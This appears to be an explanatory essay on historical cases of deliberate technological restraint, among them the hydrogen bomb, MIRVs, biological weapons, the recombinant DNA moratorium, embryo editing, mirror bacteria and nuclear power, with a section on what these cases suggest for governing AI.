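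Truman's restraint also had limits. He kept the bombs under civilian control, but in September 1948 he approved a policy that America must be ready to use them in a war. He told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to decide to use them, but would do so if necessary. The Soviet Union had begun blockading West Berlin that June. America flew in supplies, and the Soviet Union did not attack the aircraft or invade. Soviet leaders feared the American bomb throughout this period, but *The Soviet Union versus the United States* finds little direct evidence of how it affected their decisions over Berlin.

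### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb works by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make hydrogen atoms fuse, which releases far more energy, and designers can increase its power almost without limit by adding cheap fuel. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and his allies urged the US government to build a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. Lilienthal, who now headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

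The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. All eight members present opposed making that effort, though they recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use. They estimated that a hydrogen bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and devastate 20 to 100 times the area. (The area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy.) No military target was that large, so using the weapon would mean killing vast numbers of civilians.

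The majority's six members wanted America to renounce the weapon unconditionally, as it later did with biological weapons. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if the Soviet Union ever used one, America could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. They also hoped that America's example would put some limit on how destructive war could become.

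The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to say so publicly and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test. The whole committee agreed that nobody could know whether a design worked without testing it, so a country that broke the pledge could not have finished the weapon in secret. But a successful test would have given that country a lead. Fermi and Rabi relied on America's atomic bombs to deter an attack during the years the United States would need to catch up.

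Supporters of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviet Union would eventually build one, and that America would then become a second-rate power or have to surrender. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. Most of the Atomic Energy Commission's members sided with the scientific advisers, but on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that America would go ahead. *NSC-68*, a chapter on American strategy, notes that he also ordered a review of the country's aims in light of possible Soviet hydrogen bombs. According to The New York Review of Books, neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative, so nobody found out how Stalin would have answered Fermi and Rabi.

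Secrecy was no longer an option. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1990) reports that Klaus Fuchs, who confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946. The tests followed quickly:

| Date | Country | Explosive power (tons of TNT) | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | 10 million | First hydrogen bomb, too heavy to be a practical weapon |
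| November 1952 | United States | 500,000 | Very large atomic bomb, with no fusion |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | About 400,000 | Bomb with some fusion, in a design that could not reach millions of tons |
| March 1954 | United States | 15 million | Hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | A few million | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb |

### Could America have waited?

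Herbert York, the first director of the laboratory that America founded in 1952 to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, later concluded that waiting would have been safe. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) imagines two histories in which Truman decides against the bomb and the Soviet Union goes ahead anyway. In both, the Soviet test of August 1953 alarms America into starting a crash programme. York thought America would then have taken about as long to develop the bomb as it actually did, or somewhat less, because it would have had better computers and results from smaller fusion experiments.

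| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

York thought American restraint would probably have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, because the American test in 1952 showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed. The Franck Report had made a similar point about revealing the atomic bomb. Fallout from the 1952 test might also have given Soviet scientists clues to the design, although they later said they had bungled the analysis.

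Even in York's worst case, the two countries would have tested hydrogen bombs within months of each other, and America would still have had far more atomic bombs. It could also have built more of its 500,000-ton atomic bombs. By the two-thirds rule, seven or eight of these would have devastated about the same area as the 10-million-ton hydrogen bomb tested in 1952. The Soviet Union would have gained little by attacking a country that could still destroy its cities.

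York's worst case assumes that the Soviet Union gives America a warning in 1953, so a worse one is possible. If the first sign had instead been the true Soviet hydrogen bomb of November 1955, America would have tested its own between December 1957 and July 1958, based on York's estimate of how long it needed. The Soviet Union would have had a monopoly for two to three years. America's atomic bombs would probably still have deterred an attack, but the politics would have been harder. An American president might have struggled to explain why the country had chosen to let the Soviet Union go first. The first Soviet atomic bomb had shocked most officials and members of Congress, even though it arrived when scientists had said it would.

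York also knew the dates of the Soviet tests, which Truman could not have known. But the committee had made its central argument, that atomic bombs were enough to retaliate with, in 1949, without hindsight. York argues convincingly that waiting would not have exposed America to defeat. It is less clear how much America would have gained from waiting. He hoped a delay would leave the matter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, but he put the chance of success at much less than even. He thought the benefit would have been large enough to justify a small risk.

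### Several warheads on one missile

In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which allowed one missile to send several warheads to different targets. MIRVs made striking first more tempting. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its silo. If each missile has one warhead, the attacker can fire all its missiles and destroy only 500. If each missile has three, it can attack all 1,000 with 667 of its own and keep 333 in reserve. Each country then has reason to fire its missiles before it loses them.

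The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw MIRVs as essential to offset them. The Pentagon was also enthusiastic about MIRVs. The United States had the weapon ready, while the Soviet Union planned to build its own but had not yet tested any, so the United States would have given up more under a ban. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) describes how the administration offered a ban on terms that the Soviet Union was sure to refuse, including inspections of its air-defence missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars. Kissinger later wrote that the offer would make the administration look as though it had favoured broad limits.

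The arms agreements of 1972 left MIRVs unrestricted, and the Soviet Union deployed its own in the mid-1970s. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a study of the negotiations, concludes that Nixon and Kissinger had misjudged how fast the Soviet programme would move. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger recalled that in March 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed limits of 1,100 missiles with MIRVs for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger thought an advantage of 100 was too small and asked for more. When he wrote about it in 1983, the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 such missiles.

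In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Yet in July 1970 he had warned Nixon in a memorandum that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union developed MIRVs too. He had foreseen the danger but gave more weight to the immediate advantage. If America had renounced MIRVs, the Soviet Union might have built them anyway. But the best time to propose a ban was before America had finished its own tests, when both countries would have been giving up the same thing.

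### The nuclear analogy for AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several cite the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will reject any agreement that locks in one country's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until those powers have a similar shared interest.

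Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity, notes that spies stole secrets even from the atomic bomb project. He concludes that an AI developer should not put off safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and it would have little time left. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage deliberation within a government and trust between governments. They also see some encouragement in the 1940s, when the shock of the bomb led powerful people to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

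The clearest practical lesson for AI from nuclear weapons is to control the physical inputs. Uranium was the obvious input to control for nuclear weapons, and several researchers propose controlling advanced computer chips for AI because few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. And once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it without the chips its developer needed to train it, whereas a stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium.

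Other differences between nuclear weapons and AI directly affect the case for restraint. Governments controlled the bomb from the start, while private companies develop most advanced AI. AI has uses throughout the economy, so holding it back means giving up more than forgoing a weapon with no civilian use. Fermi and Rabi could rely on detecting a nuclear test from far away, but a company can train and test an AI model without producing a comparable signal.

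Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the comparison fails, because it supplies concepts, shows which mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is reasonable, but her method favours this conclusion because she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Researchers who found nothing useful in that history were unlikely to appear in her sample. The works also rely on the same few events, so their agreement is not independent evidence that AI will follow a similar course.

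## When have scientists and governments stopped voluntarily, and did it last?

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and has not openly returned to them, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty that followed. Geneticists paused some experiments in 1974 and resumed most of them under safety rules within about two years. In 2015 scientists agreed that nobody should yet make genetically edited babies, but three years later a scientist announced that he had made some. In 2024 researchers warned against building mirror-image bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make.

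### Biological weapons

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near an army proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. Public anger extended beyond chemical weapons such as nerve gas to biological weapons, and America's use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was already drawing protests abroad. In 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of both kinds of weapon. Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November that year, and in February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

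Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the biological weapons programme had just reached fruition after 25 years when it was stopped. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a few aircraft could infect people across thousands of square kilometres. This counts against the usual suspicion that a weapon was given up because it didn't work.

Officials had military reasons for giving up biological weapons anyway. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they are little use in a battle, and wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict. America could already deter a germ attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Biological weapons were also cheap compared with nuclear ones, so if America perfected them, it would show poorer countries how to threaten it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them, but most other officials involved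 thought America would lose little by giving them up.

Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile and continued only defensive research. It relied on its own agencies to obey Nixon's order, but in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people.

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and the American decision made one possible. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The treaty does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union opposed them, and the United States was willing to do without them because it had already decided the weapons were not worth having. A member that suspects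 another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole Soviet biological weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and could make anthrax by the ton. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

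The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for about two decades, and it took an accident and a defector to expose it. Inspectors would also have struggled to detect the cheating, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. Even a country's purpose can be unclear. In 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The agency said this was defensive research, but the United States would probably not have accepted that explanation from Moscow. Countries spent the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

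Nixon's decision was still defensible despite Soviet cheating, because his reasons did not depend on Soviet honesty. If the Soviet Union had attacked with germs, an American stock of anthrax would not have cured anyone, and America could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The main reason to keep the arsenal would have been to persuade Soviet leaders to trade away theirs, but they broke even the agreement they signed. Oppenheimer's committee had used similar reasoning about the hydrogen bomb in 1949. It was more persuasive for germ weapons because they added less to what America already had.

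Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons had unintended consequences, which the weapons analyst Tucker examined along with how the government reached it. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to America, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the renunciation was a trick. America could have tried to convince them by inviting Soviet inspectors to its old plants, though a government that wanted the weapons might have ignored what they found. America made a more serious mistake by behaving as though the treaty had removed the danger. It spent relatively little on defences while Soviet scientists worked on antibiotic-resistant strains. A country can safely give up a weapon that its rival keeps if it has another way to deter an attack, but it still has to prepare for one.

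### Recombinant DNA

Soviet officials founded Biopreparat partly to exploit recombinant DNA technology, a new way of joining DNA from different organisms. Western scientists were then worrying about its risks. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. A colleague at another laboratory asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

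By 1973 the technique was easy enough for many laboratories to use. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, writing for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, called for a moratorium, a declared halt until stated conditions are met. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists had no power to punish anyone who refused, but nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. The field was small, its members knew one another's work, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results.

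About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do about the moratorium. Many wanted to get back to work, and some resented any limit on research. On the third evening, lawyers explained that a laboratory could be sued if its bacteria harmed someone, which focused the participants' attention. The next day the meeting agreed to replace most of the moratorium with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. The safest work would need only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier work would need sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants still wanted to put off the most dangerous experiments.

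The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into binding guidelines in June 1976. Scientists who broke them could lose NIH money, but compliance was voluntary for companies. The system relied heavily on scientists reporting themselves and one another. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The episode became public only later.

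The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Experiments had shown that the weakened laboratory bacteria survived poorly in the human gut, and specialists had concluded that ordinary genetic changes would not enable them to cause an epidemic. Human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in 1982. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think it had been a mistake.

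Nobody knew in 1974 that the danger would turn out to be small, so that outcome doesn't show the pause was wrong. The moratorium on most experiments lasted about seven months, and the scientists used the time to work out precautions they could loosen as evidence arrived. The 1925 pause in sales of leaded petrol was similarly short, but afterwards the companies that sold the fuel controlled most of the research.

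A better criticism of Asilomar is that the scientists chose a question they could answer. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, and focused on whether bacteria might escape by accident. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. The historian Sheldon Krimsky and others have since argued that the scientists kept control of the matter by treating it as one of laboratory safety, and so shut out people who wanted to ask what the technique was for. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was preparing to use the same technique for weapons.

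The organisers could reasonably argue that a four-day meeting that tried to settle the future of human genetics would probably have settled nothing. But ordinary citizens could have taken part without disrupting the actual meeting. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, few of whom had any scientific training. After several months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

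### Heritable genome editing

The question that Asilomar set aside came back after 2012, when the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen place. Editing an adult's blood cells affects only that person, but editing an embryo affects nearly every cell of the resulting child, who can pass the change on to their own children. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies, and said that many of the edits had gone wrong.

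That December the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed on its use. They supported laboratory research on embryos and did not call for a moratorium. They had no way to check what clinics did. In 2017 a committee of the American academies set out strict conditions under which a trial might be acceptable.

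On 25 November 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had edited human embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make the girls resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but a routine way of preparing sperm already protects children from infection, so the girls had no medical need for the edit. He had not reproduced the natural mutation that gives resistance, and at least one twin had a mixture of edited and unedited cells. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year.

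Several scientists abroad knew about He Jiankui's plan to implant edited embryos or about the pregnancy that followed. Some told him privately that they disapproved, but none raised the alarm in public. China's 2003 rules forbade what he did but carried no serious penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

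In March 2019 Berg joined 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries in asking governments for a moratorium on the birth of gene-edited children, lasting perhaps five years. After that, any country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice and consulted others. Opponents thought a moratorium would be hard to lift and would not stop someone like He Jiankui. No treaty followed, but many countries already had laws. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred its drug regulator from considering applications to try it.

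In the seven years after He Jiankui's announcement, nobody else reported the birth of an edited baby. His punishment probably helped, but so did a lack of demand, since most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose one without it.

Commercial interest grew in 2025. An American company called Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryos could be edited safely, and promised not to use the technique until it had shown that they could. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio had similar ambitions. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing.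 Their members treat patients with edits that are not passed on to children. A scandal over edited babies could damage that business, so they had a commercial reason to want restraint, much as DuPont came to want limits on CFCs.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made of mirror-image molecules.

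In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in the journal Science against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering much of an immune response. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It would have trouble feeding on most sugars and proteins, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and engineers could give it the ability to use others. The researchers thought that building one was at least a decade away. They asked funders not to support attempts to do so, but wanted work on mirror-image molecules to continue.

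The warning was more credible because some of its signatories had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and stopped. In February 2025, a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar issued a public appeal against creating mirror life. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held conferences on the subject that year, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

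Agreeing that mirror bacteria should not be built was easier than deciding how to prevent it, which requires judging which earlier step goes too far. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror-image drugs cheaper to produce, but it would also solve one of the hardest problems in building a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who has made large mirror-image enzymes, objects that mirror bacteria are so far off that restrictions now would mostly harm useful research.

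The researchers spoke up early, when, according to the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easiest to control. No company sells a product that depends on mirror cells, and few scientists have built a career on them. This makes control easier, but it also means the researchers have given up little so far. Restraint will be harder to maintain if the earlier steps toward mirror cells become profitable. The people checking compliance will then probably have to monitor the few laboratories and suppliers able to make large mirror-image molecules.

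### How many cases are there?

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many need much more investigation. In Verfassungsblog he mentions a 250-year firearms ban in Japan, American missile defences in space, and the "death dust" radiological weapons that America, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. He thinks the record is imperfect but better than one would expect if states simply pursued their interests.

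Electric cars show how uncertain a candidate for voluntary restraint can be. In the 1900s they had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars, and Maas attributes their decline to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine and better suited to touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, replying to him on a discussion forum, found this very implausible. Batteries were poor, and the energy they stored for their weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. More demand might have brought better batteries sooner, but a fivefold gap is a lot to attribute to fashion. On either account, drivers were choosing the car they preferred, so the decline was not a case of restraint.

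In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that societies have often stifled one industry while the rest of the economy carried on, and that most of the evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. He thinks preventing an invention is easier than stopping its spread, because innovation depends on a few unusual places and seldom moves elsewhere when a government suppresses it. For example, countries that still build nuclear power plants use designs from before 1970.

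The figure of 50 years is weaker evidence than it seems of how long pauses last. Most of the technologies on the list date from after 1945, so a pause on one of them could hardly have lasted much longer, and many of the pauses are still going on. The list also leaves out pauses that ended quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA. Heninger includes some technologies that offer little temptation, such as cloning a country's best soldiers. A cloned soldier would take about 18 years to grow up and might not want to fight.

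The same objection applies to the cases above. In this small sample, restraint lasted longest where people gave up least by stopping. The United States gave up biological weapons when it had nuclear weapons. The Soviet government valued biological weapons more than the American one did, and it cheated. Most couples don't need to edit their embryos, and nobody can yet profit from a mirror bacterium. Geneticists badly wanted to use recombinant DNA, and they stopped for only a few months.

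Maas partly agrees. He thinks the features that encouraged restraint in the past include long and uncertain development with no profitable uses before the product works, control by a single institution, and public dislike of the technology. Mirror life has the first feature. Maas finds these features weaker or absent in AI.

### What did holding back cost?

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to answer the objection about weak incentives by estimating how much people gave up. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these rough figures:

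| Technology | Who held back | Value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | International bodies and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Covid vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives |

The geoengineering figure is for the whole world. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, between a thousandth and a hundredth of that figure. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company that tried geoengineering might lose customers in the backlash. The study found that two proposed outdoor experiments since 2010 did not go ahead, partly because environmental groups campaigned against them.

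That restraint is now weakening. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that Stardust, an Israeli-American company, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell the system to governments. A smaller American company, Make Sunsets, already releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits". In September 2026, *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) announced a plan of 45 research activities to find out whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. Scientists could discourage one another from publishing, but they have much less influence over a company with private investors.

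Challenge trials promised larger and quicker benefits. Researchers in these trials infect a few dozen volunteers on purpose, rather than waiting for thousands to catch the disease naturally as in an ordinary vaccine trial. Rosenheck (2022) notes in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* that the risk to healthy volunteers was not low. Even so, 38,000 people offered to take part.

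AI Impacts (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought covid vaccines two months sooner. Assuming American deaths were spread evenly over 25 months, a pandemic two months shorter would have killed about 90,000 to 110,000 fewer Americans. But monthly deaths were only about 10,000 lower in the second year, when vaccines were available, than in the first, which suggests that two months would have saved about 20,000 lives. AI Impacts considers both figures underestimates. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a separate estimate of one to eight months saved, worth between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life.

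The estimate of two months depends on having everything ready by July 2020. The same study says that preparing a challenge trial usually takes 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so eight months of preparation and two of testing would have ended in November, when the ordinary trials produced their results. To finish sooner, researchers would have had to prepare in less than the study's minimum of eight months or skip steps that protect volunteers. The study also considers exposing volunteers directly to covid patients, which might have saved six months, but it calls this very speculative. Governments should probably prepare for challenge trials before a pandemic begins.

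It is also unclear who was tempted. According to AI Impacts' study, a company with a vaccine two months earlier could have made billions of dollars more, but the group's overview calls this doubtful because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. Companies also need approval from ethics boards, which are blamed if a volunteer dies and get little credit if a vaccine arrives early. The boards had no reason to be tempted, and the companies were constrained by others, so this is a weak example of restraint. It better illustrates how an institution can be too cautious when it is blamed for only one kind of mistake.

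### Nuclear power and the lives lost to caution

Nuclear power gives the clearest evidence that holding back can kill people, because when a country does without a reactor it usually burns something else. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), in its study of nuclear power, uses estimates of 25 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from natural gas and 0.03 from nuclear power. Most of the deaths from fossil fuels come from air pollution. (A terawatt-hour is about what 100,000 American homes use in a year.)

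American regulators repeatedly tightened the safety rules for nuclear plants, sometimes while a plant was half built, but the country did not ban new reactors. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. After 1978, no construction start led to a working reactor until 2013, when work began on two in Georgia.

Suppose cheaper reactors had supplied another fifth of America's electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. Replacing coal, which causes 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, would have prevented 20,000 deaths a year and saved $16 billion in direct costs. Replacing gas would have prevented about 2,400 deaths a year and saved little money. The reactors would have caused about 24 deaths a year.

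The coal figure is probably too high for the United States. The UCLA Law Review article on technological risks put deaths from American coal power at 13,200 in 2010, when coal generated about 1,800 terawatt-hours. That is about 7 deaths per terawatt-hour, and at that rate the reactors would have prevented around 6,000 deaths a year. Coal had declined to about a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so new reactors would save fewer lives now. But 6,000 deaths a year over three decades would total 180,000, far more than any nuclear accident has killed.

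Germany gave up nuclear power more openly. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, and after large protests, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided to close all of Germany's reactors. The last ones shut in April 2023. According to AI Impacts, closing the first half led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, while the benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was worth about $0.2 billion a year. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) puts the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from these deaths. Jarvis and colleagues had estimated about $12 billion in a 2019 draft. Even the lowest of these figures is many times the benefit. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger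 of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, when 94% voted against it. An Italian government that wanted to bring it back estimated that the first decision had cost more than €50 billion, but that goal gave it an obvious reason to favor a high estimate.

The largest estimate comes from a study of Chernobyl's worldwide effect. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that nuclear power grew much more slowly after the accident, especially in democracies. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports their calculation that the world built 389 fewer plants as a result, and that people in democracies lost 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States. The calculation assumes that construction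 would otherwise have kept to its earlier trend. That is doubtful for America, where companies had started no new reactors in the eight years before Chernobyl. Rising costs and slower growth in demand would probably have held construction back even without the accident.

Makarin and colleagues also found that, after Chernobyl, American politicians who took money from fossil fuel interests became more likely to vote against nuclear power, and that such donations rose. Some of the people urging caution stood to profit from it. Industry money, which had supported the dangerous product in the leaded petrol case, here helped to block the safer one. Voters could also see the risk of nuclear power much more easily than the risk of coal, because a nuclear accident makes the news around the world, while people killed by coal smoke die one at a time and rarely know the cause.

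## Why might a powerful actor limit itself?

Restraint can lead to lost money, lost influence and deaths, as Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors did, so a powerful actor needs a reason for it. The actor may have obligations to the people a technology could permanently harm, it may be wrong about what is safe, or it may have no right to decide for everyone else. It may also gain more in the long run by limiting itself.

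### A duty to heed bad prognoses

Older moral rules, such as loving your neighbour, concern people who are alive at the same time and can deal with one another. Hans Jonas (1973), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that these rules suited an age when human actions had small effects. People needed little foresight to behave well, and nobody blamed them for distant consequences. Modern technology can alter the whole planet for good, and each alteration makes past experience a poorer guide to the next. Jonas, a German-born philosopher who worked in America, developed the argument in a book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*. It runs roughly as follows:

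1. Some technologies could end humanity, or damage it beyond recognition, for all later generations.
2. People's power to act has outgrown their ability to predict the results.
3. Future people cannot vote, protest or demand compensation.
4. People may gamble with their own interests, but nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity.
5. So anyone whose action might have such a result must give warnings of disaster more weight than promises of benefit.

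Jonas wrote that "ignorance of the ultimate implications becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint", whereas most people would treat it as a reason not to worry yet. He also thought that people do not naturally fear for strangers who will live centuries from now, so they have to imagine possible disasters on purpose, which he called the "heuristics of fear". These imagined disasters would resemble scenarios more than forecasts, since he wanted them to show what was at stake and not how likely it was.

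Jonas admitted that he could not prove the duty, since someone who prefers a happy present to any future at all does not contradict himself. In the book he tried to derive the duty from biology, arguing that living things strive to go on living and that having purposes is better than having none. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, points to an endnote in which Jonas concedes that this step exploits a preference his readers already have. Since nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, the missing proof is a smaller problem than the rule about prognoses.

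The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes a similar rule, the precautionary principle, under which regulators should act against possible harms before anyone has proved them. Weaker versions only rule out using uncertainty as an excuse to delay cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require anyone proposing an action to prove that it is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. For example, keeping Germany's nuclear reactors open risked an accident, but closing them meant more deaths from coal smoke, so a regulator who applied the strong principle consistently could have done neither.

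Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and miss the rest. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and they trust whatever is natural. They remember vivid hazards, neglect how unlikely those hazards are, and overlook the side effects of regulation.

Jonas's defenders can answer that his rule covers much less, because it applies only when humanity itself is at stake. No reactor accident could end humanity, so the rule gave Germany no reason to close its plants. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019), Bertrand Guillaume adds that the legal principle allows provisional measures, which officials adjust as science improves, whereas Jonas's duty is absolute and rests on the assumption that the uncertainty is permanent. Even Sunstein proposes a narrow "anti-catastrophe principle"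 for the worst risks in *Laws of Fear* (2005).

The two then disagree mainly about where to set the threshold. A hostile review in the magazine America argues that if nuclear accidents can be catastrophic, Sunstein cannot support both his principle and nuclear power. The reviewer has in mind an accident that might kill 150,000 people, which is terrible but far below Jonas's threshold.

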